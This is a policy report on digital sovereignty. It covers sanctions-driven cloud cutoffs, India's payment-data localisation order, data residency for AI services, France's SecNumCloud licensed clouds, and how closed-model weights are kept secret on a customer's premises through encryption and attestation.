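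Nayara's case supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Microsoft restored the service within days, while Nayara was still on the EU's sanctions list, so either the sanctions had never required the suspension or Microsoft found a lawful way around them. At the ICC, the disconnection seems to have covered only the sanctioned person, as the sanctions required. The Dutch government is nevertheless talking to the court's suppliers to prevent over-compliance, since each new listing makes it harder for suppliers to tell which services they can safely provide.

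Suppliers also have a commercial reason to maintain service. The Microsoft vice-president told the MPs that a company which willingly cut off its customers would not be in business for long. A finance ministry should matter more to Microsoft than a small Russian-owned bank did, and cutting it off would attract far more attention. This is only partly reassuring, because Nayara was a large company in an important market and Microsoft still suspended its service before restoring it.

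### What a local court can order

The Amsterdam judge applied article 105b of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act. Since 2017, it has required anyone who holds a bankrupt company's records in the course of business to give them to the trustees in readable form, including records in a cloud. The judge found it implausible that Microsoft would run any significant risk under the sanctions by complying. He also accused the company of playing hide-and-seek because it had not disclosed which of its companies the trustees should sue.

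The penalty reversed Microsoft's incentives, since refusing access could now cost it €10 million a day. VBK adds that Microsoft may have waited for a judgment so that it could justify itself to the sanctions authorities. If so, a local court can help a supplier that is willing to cooperate but wants a legal justification.

The order came nineteen days after Microsoft cut the bank off and eleven days after the bankruptcy. It gave access to the bank's records but did not revive the bank, and it could not have forced American regulators to take ATB off their sanctions list. The insolvency scholar Wessels (2023), in *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*, thinks even this limited order went far. The judge had relied on the creditors' interest in a quick settlement, but the deposit guarantee scheme may have covered the account holders anyway.

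Another insolvent company, the British cargo airline CargoLogicAir, had less success. It had a sanctioned Russian owner and went into administration in November 2022. In June 2024 its administrator was still complaining that Microsoft would not give her access to the airline's accounts, according to ch-aviation's *Administrators of UK's CargoLogicAir mull Microsoft lawsuit*.

The Delhi case could have settled the harder question of whether a local judge can make a foreign supplier keep serving a customer when another jurisdiction's sanctions may forbid it. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped Nayara, but Microsoft was also talking to the EU, and those talks may have helped too.

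A court that applied the Dutch rule to a withdrawn AI service could probably order the supplier to release a bankrupt customer's files and past exchanges with the model. An order to hand over the model's weights would be much harder to justify, because they belong to the developer and were never the customer's records. An order to keep answering requests would require the supplier to continue the service that the sanctions prohibit.

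### Losing a service and replacing it

| Customer | From listing to loss of service | Restoration or replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam Trade Bank | About 8 days after the American listing | Service not restored before the bankruptcy; court ordered access to records 19 days after the cut |
| ICC prosecutor | At most about three months | Proton Mail for the prosecutor; the court's move to openDesk, confirmed almost nine months after the first sanctions, was unfinished in 2026 |
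| Nayara Energy | At most 10 days | Rediff as a stopgap; Microsoft restored service on or just before 30 July |

Both companies lost their services within ten days of a listing, much less time than a large organisation needs to change its main software supplier. Email is relatively easy to replace, and Khan and Nayara both found other providers quickly. But the ICC's prosecutors also rely on American companies to store and search their evidence. In 2022 the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne, an evidence-review system from a Chicago company, and in 2023 the prosecutor's office began using an evidence store from a Boston company. An office suite such as openDesk would not replace either system, and moving the evidence would be a separate and probably longer job.

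## India's payment-data rule: what data localization secures

In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to store payment records only in India, so that its supervisors could get them without asking anyone abroad. The trustees of Amsterdam Trade Bank, by contrast, needed a court order to reach records in an American company's cloud. American card networks lobbied against India's order for months and eventually complied. The order gave supervisors the records but left the companies in control of the networks. AI companies now sell a similar arrangement called "data residency", under which data can leave the country in more ways.

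### The order of April 2018

The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) is a one-page directive to everyone who runs a payment system in the country, including card networks and banks. It required them to store all the data from those systems, including the full details of each transaction, "only in India". If part of a payment took place abroad, they could also keep the data on that part there. They had six months to comply and until 15 October to report that they had. By 31 December each company also had to submit a board-approved audit report from an auditor on the list kept by CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency.

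The Reserve Bank said it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the data. At the time, the global card companies stored and processed Indian transactions abroad.

American Express, Mastercard and Visa lobbied jointly against the order. According to The Wire's *India Resists Lobbying by US Payment Firms to Ease Local Data Storage*, they wanted to keep at least a backup abroad and said the order would cost them millions of dollars and make cross-border fraud patterns harder to detect. Their Indian competitors Paytm and RuPay already stored their data in India. In October 2018, according to Inc42, Visa and Mastercard reportedly asked for another twelve months, and two US senators urged Prime Minister Narendra Modi to soften India's position. The Reserve Bank refused to extend the deadline. Industry sources quoted by NDTV said it also refused to allow "mirroring", in which a company keeps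 one copy of its data in India and another abroad.

The order did not specify where companies could process payments. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2019), a set of answers to companies' questions, allowed processing abroad if the company deleted the foreign copy and stored the data in India. The deadline for both was one business day or 24 hours after processing, whichever came first. The data included names, phone numbers, account details, passwords and amounts.

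This partly answers the objection about fraud. A network can still check an Indian payment abroad at the moment of purchase, but it cannot keep records of Indian payments there to compare with later ones.

### Three bars on new customers

Compliance was patchy for more than two years. Bhatia (2021) reports in *India's Ban on 'System Providers'* that several banks argued the order did not apply to them, and thinks the Reserve Bank probably held off on enforcement because it was still negotiating.

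In April 2021 the Reserve Bank of India barred American Express and Diners Club from taking on new domestic customers (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI takes supervisory action on Card Networks*, 2021). It did the same to Mastercard in July (Reserve Bank of India, 2021). Existing cards kept working.

| Network | Bar took effect | Bar lifted | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners Club | 1 May 2021 | 9 November 2021 | Just over 6 months |
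| Mastercard | 22 July 2021 | 16 June 2022 | Almost 11 months |
| American Express | 1 May 2021 | 24 August 2022 | Almost 16 months |

The Reserve Bank of India cited "satisfactory compliance" when it lifted the first bar, on Diners Club (*RBI lifts the business restrictions imposed on Diners Club International Ltd*, 2021). It used the same words about Mastercard (Reserve Bank of India, 2022) and American Express.

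Mastercard was the hardest case because it had about a third of the Indian card network market. It began storing data in Pune, India, in 2018, but a source told Anand, Kalra and Rocha that it still processed part of each transaction abroad. Their sources said the Reserve Bank rejected a Deloitte audit because it did not clearly state how long Mastercard took to delete the foreign copies. Mastercard had already received several extensions and asked for more time when the last one ran out. The bank's public statement did not include these details. If the sources are right, Mastercard lost eleven months of new business largely because the audit was unclear about deletion times.

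Kalra (2021) obtained emails in which a senior US trade official called the measures "draconian" and discussed approaching the Reserve Bank. The bar on Mastercard nevertheless stayed in place until the following June.

Several circumstances helped the Reserve Bank. Card networks need its authorisation to operate in India, and the payments law let it restrict them without suing them first. It could stop their growth without disabling anyone's card, although Indian banks that issued Mastercards feared losing income while they arranged to work with other networks. Those banks could turn to Visa and RuPay. Mastercard also considered India a key growth market. Indians had 900 million debit and credit cards in March 2018 and made $52 billion of transactions with them that month.

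The order was also easy to audit, because checking where a company stores a record and when it deleted a copy is much simpler than judging whether a payment network or an AI model is safe or fair.

### What supervisors got

The order gave supervisors records of what the networks had done, but no right to inspect the software that did it. The bars were an unusually effective remedy. The rule also helped keep payment data confidential, because companies needed the Reserve Bank's approval to share it with a foreign regulator, though a company's home government may make conflicting legal demands.

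The order did not give India any say over how the network behaved. Mastercard still wrote its software and its rules, such as what a bank must do when a customer disputes a charge. The order also did not protect continuity of service. If Mastercard had stopped serving India in 2021, and part of each transaction ran abroad, the data centre in Pune would have held a record of past payments but could not have approved new ones on its own. The Reserve Bank had asked only for access to data, so these gaps are not failures of the order, but they do limit what another government can expect from copying it.

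### Where an AI service keeps and processes data

Data residency is a supplier's promise to keep certain data or processing in a place the customer chooses. For an AI service, at least four things have to be located: the stored requests and answers, the chips that run the model, the logs the supplier keeps to detect misuse, and the staff who can access any of these.

OpenAI offered its API customers ten storage regions in late November 2026. It promised local inference in three of them, the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In the other seven, including India, Japan, Canada and Britain, it promised only storage and might run the model elsewhere. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a narrower choice for the company's own API. Customers can limit inference to the United States or allow it anywhere, but storage is available only in the United States.

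Customers in India can get a stronger guarantee through Amazon. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) announced in August that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, could run entirely within the country, in data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement for Claude, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible*. The guarantee therefore depends on the seller as well as the model.

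Even "inference in the region" can cover less than a customer expects. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* limits the promise to the specialised chips (GPUs) that run the model. Ordinary processors elsewhere may still do other work, such as extracting the text from an uploaded PDF. A hospital in Lyon could therefore choose European inference and still have a patient's file processed on another continent before it reaches the model.

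Google Cloud likewise separates storage from processing. A customer can store data in one chosen location and use a "global" connection that may process requests anywhere in the world.

OpenAI by default keeps safety logs of API use, which may contain requests and answers, for up to 30 days. A customer who chooses a region outside the United States must first get approval for stricter settings that normally keep this content out of the logs. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw those settings from a customer for particular models while it investigates a severe risk, and its staff may then read content that its filters flag.

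### A disputed card payment

Suppose a payments company in Pune buys ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's plan for smaller organisations, and can choose India as its storage region. An employee pastes in a complaint from a customer who was charged twice and asks for a draft reply. The complaint includes the customer's name, phone number, account number and the amount.

OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* explains that the chosen region does not determine where the model runs. If that region is outside the United States, OpenAI also keeps a copy of every request and answer in the United States "for a limited time" for safety. The table compares three ways to write a data localization rule.

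| Part of the service | Where it is | Rule: keep a copy in India | Rule: store only in India, with one day for processing abroad | Rule: run the model only in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | India | Satisfied | Satisfied | Does not apply |
| Inference | Possibly abroad | Does not apply | Allowed if no copy remains abroad after a day | Broken if the model runs abroad |
| Safety copy | United States | Does not apply | Broken if it lasts more than a day | Does not apply |
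| Staff access | Possibly from abroad | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The middle rule follows the Reserve Bank's order as clarified in 2019. It would prohibit keeping a safety copy abroad for a week, even if the chat history in India also contained the customer's complaint. The rule on inference would allow that copy because it restricts only where the model runs. None of the three rules would stop an employee abroad from opening records stored in India.

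It is less certain that the Reserve Bank's order covers this complaint. The order extends to vendors that payment companies hire to provide payment services, and a chatbot that drafts letters may not count as a payment service. If the company moved to one of the models on Amazon's Indian servers, it would know where inference took place but would still have to check its other duties. eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* also notes that inference in India does not automatically satisfy the country's data-protection or industry rules.

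### The cost of keeping it local

The card companies that warned of millions of dollars in costs wanted the order reversed. AI companies' published prices are more precise but cover only part of the cost. OpenAI adds 10 percent for data residency on eligible API models released since 5 March 2026, so a ministry that would otherwise spend $500,000 a year on such models would pay $50,000 more. In India, the surcharge would cover local storage, but OpenAI does not promise local inference there.

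Anthropic also charges 10 percent extra to keep inference in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power already is. It probably charges more because it can no longer send those requests to whichever chips are free. The surcharge is therefore a poor guide to the cost of setting up a service in a country with few suitable data centres. Amazon adds no surcharge for keeping requests within a region, although it sells some models more cheaply with worldwide routing, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*.

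Customers may also have to accept an older model. At the start of November 2026, Amazon could run Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 within India, but it offered Indian customers their successors, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, only with worldwide routing. Fable 5.1 had the same restriction. In August, ChatGPT customers who wanted inference in the United Arab Emirates could use only GPT-5.2, while Amazon was already selling GPT-5.6 in India.

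India's market is large enough for suppliers to make these arrangements. A smaller country that imposed the same rule might find no supplier willing to offer a local service. Singh and Sengupta warn that extreme measures, such as banning foreign cloud providers, can especially harm innovation and trade in smaller economies.

### What a local inference rule would have to specify

A government could require that certain AI requests never leave the country. A rule that said only "Inference must take place in India" would not be enough, because a supplier could comply and still send much of the content abroad. A workable rule would have to settle the following points.

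- The users and data it covers. A public hospital's patient records may justify an older model, while a tourist office's brochures do not.
- The steps that must happen locally. These should include text extraction, safety filters, search indexes and temporary copies, as well as the model's own computation. The rule must also say whether the model may send parts of a request to outside tools such as web search.
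- The time limit for any copy abroad, including safety logs. A strict limit may mean that developers have to review flagged requests inside the country.
- The conditions for access from abroad. The rule could forbid foreign staff to open readable content, or allow it for repairs if the supplier records each occasion.
- The response to an outage. If the data centres in both Mumbai and Hyderabad fail, the supplier needs to know whether it may send requests to Singapore or must stop answering.
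- The models on offer. Without a limit on how far the local version may lag behind the one sold elsewhere, a supplier could comply with an obsolete model.
- The evidence. Anthropic's API reports where inference ran with each response, and Amazon lets customers keep their own logs of requests. Both records come from the supplier's systems, so an independent auditor would need access to those systems too.

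None of these provisions would guarantee continued access, since Anthropic could still withdraw a model that runs in Mumbai. To secure it, a government would need separate terms on notice and withdrawal, or on who holds the model's weights.

Enforcement would also be harder than it was for payments. A government that does not license AI companies cannot suspend their licences, but it can place the duty on the banks, insurers and hospitals it already supervises. These institutions would have to write the duty into their contracts with suppliers. Bhatia describes something similar in India, where banks and payment companies used contracts to extend the storage rule to online merchants that the Reserve Bank did not regulate. A bank supervisor could order its banks to stop using an AI service that breaks the rule, and that threat would be credible if the banks had another service to switch to.

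## France's SecNumCloud and American cloud technology under licence

India's payment rule dictated where companies kept their records. France also regulates who owns and runs a cloud, because American law can apply to an American company's data anywhere in the world. Two French companies, S3NS and Bleu, now run Google's and Microsoft's cloud software under licence, in data centres not connected to the American firms' own clouds. This arrangement protects confidentiality well and probably rules out an overnight shutdown. But both clouds need updates from the United States, and there seems to be no public test of how long either could run safely without them.

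### What the CLOUD Act covers

In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act of 23 March 2018. The act requires any provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States. A French ministry that keeps its files in a Microsoft data centre near Paris satisfies any rule that data must stay in France, but an American court can still order Microsoft to produce the files.

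On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the senators asked about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public services. PPC Land reports that they asked him to guarantee that this data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement, and he could not. ActuIA quotes the company's position: "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

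Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, gave a fuller defence to a National Assembly inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She said that the act allows no bulk or automatic access, that a judge must find probable cause to believe the data contains evidence of a specific crime, and that Microsoft contests requests that are vague or conflict with another country's law. She also said that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority, and that a 2023 EU regulation lets European authorities demand electronic evidence from cloud providers wherever it is stored.

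The American power is therefore less unusual than French critics sometimes suggest, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used it against a French ministry. But Microsoft's answer concerns criminal warrants, while Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act serves intelligence agencies. Under Section 702, a court approves the government's general procedures but not each foreign target. A safeguard that only a foreign judge applies is also of little use to a state that wants to keep diplomatic or health records from a foreign government.

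Cigref, a French association of IT directors, estimates that American companies receive 83 percent of what Europe spends on business software and cloud services, according to Journal du Net's *Comparatif : que valent les clouds dits souverains des hyperscalers ?* (2026).

### What SecNumCloud requires

SecNumCloud is a certification for cloud services, which the French call a qualification. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards it. The current version of the standard, 3.2, dates from March 2022, and its main addition was protection against non-European law, according to ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). Most of its requirements concern ordinary security, such as encryption and access to buildings. These are the ones that limit foreign control:

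- Location. The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU, along with backups and technical data.
- Staff. It must also administer and supervise the service from the EU, as the data-centre vendor DC2S explains, so an engineer in Seattle cannot run it.
- Ownership. The provider must have its head office in the EU. No single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39 percent. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the board.
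- Outside suppliers. A non-European supplier must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data.
- Autonomy. The provider must be able to keep the service going with its own skills, or with help available from at least two other companies.
- Exit. The contract must let the customer recover all its data, as the government confirmed in an answer to the Assemblée nationale.

An American fund with 24 percent of a provider and a Japanese fund with 15 percent would together just reach the 39 percent ceiling. The rule treats Japanese and American investors alike and makes no exception for allies, because it is about which courts and governments can put pressure on the owners.

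Together, the ownership and supplier rules make it harder for American authorities to obtain data. If an American prosecutor serves a warrant on Google for a hospital's files at S3NS, Google can't hand them over because it has no access to them. The prosecutor would have to ask the French authorities for help or try to compel S3NS itself. The second option is harder but may be possible. A European head office greatly reduces a company's exposure to American law but doesn't eliminate it, because American courts can claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do enough business in the United States. Thales, Orange and Capgemini are all multinationals.

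France has gradually turned this voluntary standard into a requirement. Article 31 of a 2024 law on the digital economy and a decree of 14 April 2026 require certified clouds for sensitive data belonging to the state and its operators (OVHcloud, 2026). In August the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, issued an order making version 3.2 mandatory for the state's most sensitive data when it is in a private company's cloud, according to *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données* (Boero, 2026). A bill that the Senate passed and an Assembly committee then amended would extend the requirement to some local authorities.

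The rules bind French public bodies as customers, so France did not need Google's or Microsoft's agreement to impose them, but they still changed what the suppliers offered. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told the Assembly inquiry that his company, being American, could never qualify and would have disappeared from the market for sensitive data. It instead licensed its technology to a company that could qualify.

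### Who owns and runs S3NS and Bleu

In an ordinary Google data centre, Google's engineers install, monitor and repair the software. Under the licensing model, the American company supplies the software and a French company does everything else, including signing the contracts with customers.

| | S3NS | Bleu |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Thales, with Google as minority partner | Orange and Capgemini, half each |
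| Operator | S3NS | Bleu |
| Source of software and updates | Google | Microsoft |
| SecNumCloud 3.2 | Qualified on 17 December 2025 | In progress, expected by the end of 2026 |
| Main services | Computing, storage, databases and tools for developers | Azure cloud services and Microsoft 365 |

Thales is a defence and electronics company whose largest shareholder is the French state. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS with no vote or veto, according to Geraud de Lescazes. Patience (2026) reports in *S3NS & Sovereignty* that the qualified service, PREMI3NS, had to meet 276 requirements. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* calls the result the first Google Cloud region that another company operates autonomously. The qualification covers more than twenty services but no finished applications such as email or word processing.

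Microsoft has no shares in Bleu. A European Commission merger decision describes the licence for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and limits Bleu's customers to public and private French operators of vital or essential services. Bleu can also sell them Microsoft 365, the office suite many of them already use, according to a white paper from Orange Business.

Bleu has taken much longer than its founders planned. Orange and Capgemini announced it in May 2021 and began commercial operations in 2024, hoping to obtain SecNumCloud qualification in 2025 (Mobile Europe's *Capgemini and Orange's trusted cloud j-v Bleu begins commercial operations*). The target then moved to the first half of 2026. In October 2026 Bleu opened for general sale with several dozen services and planned to have about a hundred by the end of the year (Clapaud, *Le cloud Bleu est là*, 2026). It still lacked the qualification,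 which it expected by the end of the year (FrenchWeb's *Microsoft 365 dans le cloud Bleu*, 2026), and no announcement had followed by early December. Until Bleu is qualified, a ministry cannot rely on it to satisfy the August order.

The delay results from the licensing model, although some of it may be specific to Bleu. A French operator has to learn to run a system that another company designed for its own engineers, and then prove to ANSSI that the designer cannot access it. S3NS did this first, for a narrower range of services.

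Other countries are copying the approach. Microsoft has a similar agreement with Delos Cloud in Germany, and Google Cloud offers a German version of the technology behind S3NS as a preview.

### If the updates stopped

If Washington forbade Google and Microsoft to deal with the two French clouds, neither cloud should stop that day. Google describes the system it supplies to S3NS as completely standalone, with physical and logical separation from its global cloud. Microsoft told the Assembly inquiry that Bleu's services have no physical connection to Microsoft's own public cloud. Unless some component has to be regularly reauthorised by its maker, the American companies have nothing to switch off. Amsterdam Trade Bank was in a much weaker position, because Microsoft itself ran the systems the bank used.

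But the updates would stop. The Commerce Department would have a firmer legal basis for blocking them than it had for cutting off Claude Fable 5, because sending an update abroad, unlike answering a prompt, is plainly an export. Sanctions on S3NS or Bleu would also stop the updates.

A hospital can do without new features for years, but it needs security fixes much sooner. Google and Microsoft would keep fixing the same software for everyone else, and attackers can compare the fixed version with the old one to find the flaw. In July 2025 Microsoft fixed two flaws in the version of SharePoint, its document-sharing software, that customers run on their own servers. Attackers got around the fixes, and ten days after their release were breaking into organisations around the world. Microsoft issued emergency fixes over the next three days. An operator that could not get them would have had to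 take SharePoint offline or risk a break-in.

No tested figure seems to be public for how long S3NS or Bleu could run on its own, and outsiders cannot easily estimate one. SecNumCloud's rule on autonomy sets no minimum period. The SharePoint case suggests that a single serious flaw could make part of a cloud unsafe within days. Other parts might run safely for months, especially if they have no connection to the internet.

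The French engineers could write repairs themselves only if they had the source code, the right to change it and the tools to build a new version. Microsoft lets ANSSI read a selection of its source code, which helps the agency look for flaws but does not let Bleu produce a corrected Azure. The operator's experience of running software older than the current American version also matters. Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an undated community directory, describes a staging process in which Thales checks each update before S3NS installs it. If that is right, S3NS already runs slightly older software for short periods, and it can reject a suspicious update if its engineers recognise one.

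ANSSI could get a better answer by having each operator run a copy of its cloud without updates for, say, ninety days, while testers attack it using flaws that Google or Microsoft fixed elsewhere during that time. Ministries would then know roughly how long they had to move. If a cloud stayed safe for three months and a ministry needed eighteen to transfer its applications, the ministry would need another way to protect them for the remaining fifteen. SecNumCloud's exit clause guarantees the return of the data, but applications that rely on Google's or Microsoft's own tools would need rewriting.

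Aiman Ezzat, Capgemini's chief executive, defended the model before the same inquiry in March 2026. He argued that complete technological autonomy is an illusion and that a sovereign country is one that can choose its dependencies (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 11* (2026)). His company has a commercial interest in the model, but he is right that no European cloud is free of foreign parts. Even Clever Cloud, a French competitor whose founder rejects "black boxes", builds one of its services on FoundationDB, a database that Apple bought.

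Ezzat's definition doesn't cover what happens when a supplier ends the relationship. Apple has published FoundationDB's source code under an open licence, so Clever Cloud could maintain the database without Apple, which it could not do with Azure. According to *On ne rend pas un pays souverain en lui livrant une boîte* (Belfiore, 2026), Clever Cloud has also drafted a clause that would give a European public body access to its technical resources if the company came under non-European control. A comparable clause for S3NS or Bleu would have to cover source code and build tools that belong to Google or Microsoft, and those companies would have to be able to deliver them before an American order prevented it.

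### From a French rule to European ones

France has tried to get the rest of the EU to adopt similar protection. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a draft certification scheme for cloud services in December 2020, and France wanted the scheme's highest level to include rules on ownership and foreign law like those in SecNumCloud. The Netherlands and several other states objected that this would shut out American suppliers and leave buyers with fewer and perhaps worse services. A March 2024 draft replaced those rules with a request that providers disclose where they store data and which laws apply to them.

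Both sides had a reasonable case. A single European rule would create a much larger market for companies like S3NS, which must now recover the cost of a demanding qualification mostly from French customers. But the dispute was about a single pass-or-fail threshold, and states with few domestic cloud companies had more to lose from a strict one.

The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* of October 2025 instead gives a service a level from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, including jurisdiction, data and AI, operations, supply chain and technology.

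| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Non-EU parties have exclusive control |
| SEAL-1 | EU law formally applies, but enforcement is limited in practice |
| SEAL-2 | EU law is enforceable, but important non-EU dependencies remain |
| SEAL-3 | EU parties have meaningful but not full influence, and non-EU control is marginal |
| SEAL-4 | EU parties have complete control, with no critical non-EU dependencies |

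A public buyer can set a minimum level for each objective, reject any bid that falls short and then compare the rest by a weighted score. Without the minimums, high marks on some objectives could make up for low marks on others, as in Singh and Sengupta's weighted sum. Supply chain counts for 20 percent of the Commission's score and technology for 15, so a licensed American cloud with half marks on those two and full marks on everything else would still score 82.5 out of 100.

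In an unofficial assessment, the French open-source software company Abilian gave Bleu SEAL-4 for its primary jurisdiction, because only EU law governs its contracts, but SEAL-2 for exposure to foreign laws, partly because the qualification was unfinished. It also gave Bleu low scores for AI services. Abilian favours open-source alternatives and worked from published information, so the exact levels deserve less weight than the gap between them.

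The Commission used the framework in a tender for cloud services for EU institutions, worth up to €180 million over six years. According to testimony to the Assemblée nationale, the chosen suppliers include three French companies, Scaleway, OVHcloud and Clever Cloud. France's national health-data platform, which had used Microsoft, also chose Scaleway in 2026. For some public work, buyers can already find a supplier that no American company owns. OVHcloud's own public cloud platform received the SecNumCloud qualification in September, which gives French ministries an alternative to S3NS.

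The framework binds only buyers who choose to use it. In April 2025 the Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to help at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and make public purchasing of cloud services more consistent. The Act was still pending in late 2026, so a Portuguese ministry, for example, has no European duty comparable to the French one. France and Germany launched an earlier effort, Gaia-X, in 2020. It produced standards and labels for cloud services but never ran a service that a ministry could buy.

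In July 2026 Stanford HAI found that products sold as sovereign often give a country control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology. This is true of S3NS and Bleu, but French companies also control daily operations at both, so a foreign order should not stop them at once. Stanford's criticism applies more fully to an American company's own data centre in France, because the company can comply with an order by switching off the service.

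### Which AI models these clouds offer

The licensed clouds are further behind on AI than on storage or office software. In March 2026 Patience listed the "foundations" of Vertex AI, Google's service for running and adapting models, in S3NS's plan for the next eighteen months. Google told the Assembly inquiry in May that S3NS's range included AI tools. Neither statement shows that a customer can use Gemini, Google's frontier model family, on S3NS today.

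The position at Bleu is similar. In October 2026 the American data company Snowflake announced an "intention" to host its platform there, including its AI service, Cortex, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance : Snowflake se rapproche de Bleu et d'Orange Business* (2026). A ministry cannot tell from this which models it will get, or when.

Suppliers offer AI more readily in products that give less legal protection. In July Microsoft and the French developer Mistral advertised "sovereign" AI for sensitive organisations, including a version that works without an outside connection. Belfiore (2026) points out in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* that this offer does not meet ANSSI's definition. In October Microsoft added AI to the version of Azure that customers run in their own buildings. In *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local*, Ducellier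 (2026) considers this useful for keeping services running but finds that it does not resolve the exposure to American law.

Clever Cloud, a French company whose SecNumCloud qualification is still in progress, has opened its AI service to American models. A French hospital using the service would need to know where the model runs. A patient's file can stay protected if Clever Cloud runs downloaded weights on its own machines, but not if it forwards the request to an American developer.

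A qualified cloud with enough suitable chips could run an open-weight model for the hospital without involving the developer. To offer Gemini there, Google would have to put a copy of the weights on machines its staff cannot access and trust a French operator to keep them secure.

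## Closed models on a state's own premises: keys, weights and escrow

Some developers of closed models now let customers run them in buildings the developer does not own. The customer gets the chips and a copy of the weights, usually encrypted so that the customer cannot read them. If the developer or its government later wants to stop the model, whether it can do so depends largely on who controls the decryption key.

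### From Los Alamos to NATO

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. The representative carried locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's best models. Keating (2026) reports this in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes at length.

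OpenAI agreed in January to install a model on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with two other weapons laboratories, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. In August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado's 2,560 NVIDIA superchips, on a classified network, for research on subjects such as how plutonium ages. Demand was overwhelming from the start. A laboratory staff member told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

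A developer will physically hand over its weights to a customer it trusts enough. OpenAI did so for a laboratory of its own government, which had its own guards and needed no export licence. A middle power would have to get similar terms from a foreign company.

Google sells foreign governments Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's site. Google Cloud describes it as "fully managed" and offers it either connected or air-gapped. The air-gapped version has no link to the internet or to Google's public cloud. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency bought that version for a centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where NATO and Ukrainian staff study the lessons of Russia's war. Google Cloud (2025) promised that the agency would keep direct control of its data and that the data would stay on NATO territory.

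Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* reports that the air-gapped version includes Gemini and machine translation, but perhaps not everything in the online version. The price and timetable are not public. In April 2026, NVIDIA still described Gemini on its Blackwell chips in Google Distributed Cloud as a preview, so it is unclear how soon the analysts in Bydgoszcz could use it.

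Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract for the same air-gapped system in September 2025. Google Cloud (2025) said it would hire a dedicated team in Britain to manage the technology. The data stays in the country, but the engineers, who may well be British, work for an American company. When Google announced the two deals, it did not disclose who would hold the keys to any model weights, how often it would have to supply newer models, or what the customers could keep if the contracts ended.

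Amazon's offer is more recent and less isolated. In December 2026 it added Claude and OpenAI's models to AI Factories, its service for putting Amazon equipment in customers' data centres (Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026)). The customer provides the space and electricity, and Amazon operates the system (EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026)). Requests and answers stay on the premises. But the customer manages the system through one of Amazon's ordinary cloud regions, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

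This protects confidentiality better than the regional services described earlier, which run on Amazon's own sites, but it adds little continuity of service. An order to Anthropic or Amazon could probably still stop Claude, even though the chips running it would be on the customer's premises.

### How a developer keeps its weights secret

Suppose Anthropic agreed to run Claude in a data centre owned by the Norwegian government. Norway's technicians could open any cabinet and copy any disk, but Anthropic would want to keep them from obtaining usable weights. It could use confidential computing, in which the chips close off part of the machine even to the people who own and run it. The system would typically start up as follows.

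1. Anthropic encrypts the weights and delivers the file. The technicians can copy it, but it is useless without the key.
2. When a server starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If anyone has changed a single line, the fingerprint is different.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. It also signs a random number that it has just received from a separate computer, the key server, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one. The GPUs produce a similar signed statement. These statements are known as attestations.
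4. The key server checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the fingerprints with a list of software that Anthropic has approved.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the weights key, itself encrypted so that only the closed part of that machine can read it.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside the closed part and starts answering requests.

The processor and the GPU both have to take part, because weights and text pass through both. One software company quoted by Google Cloud says it needs signed proof from each chip for this kind of assurance.

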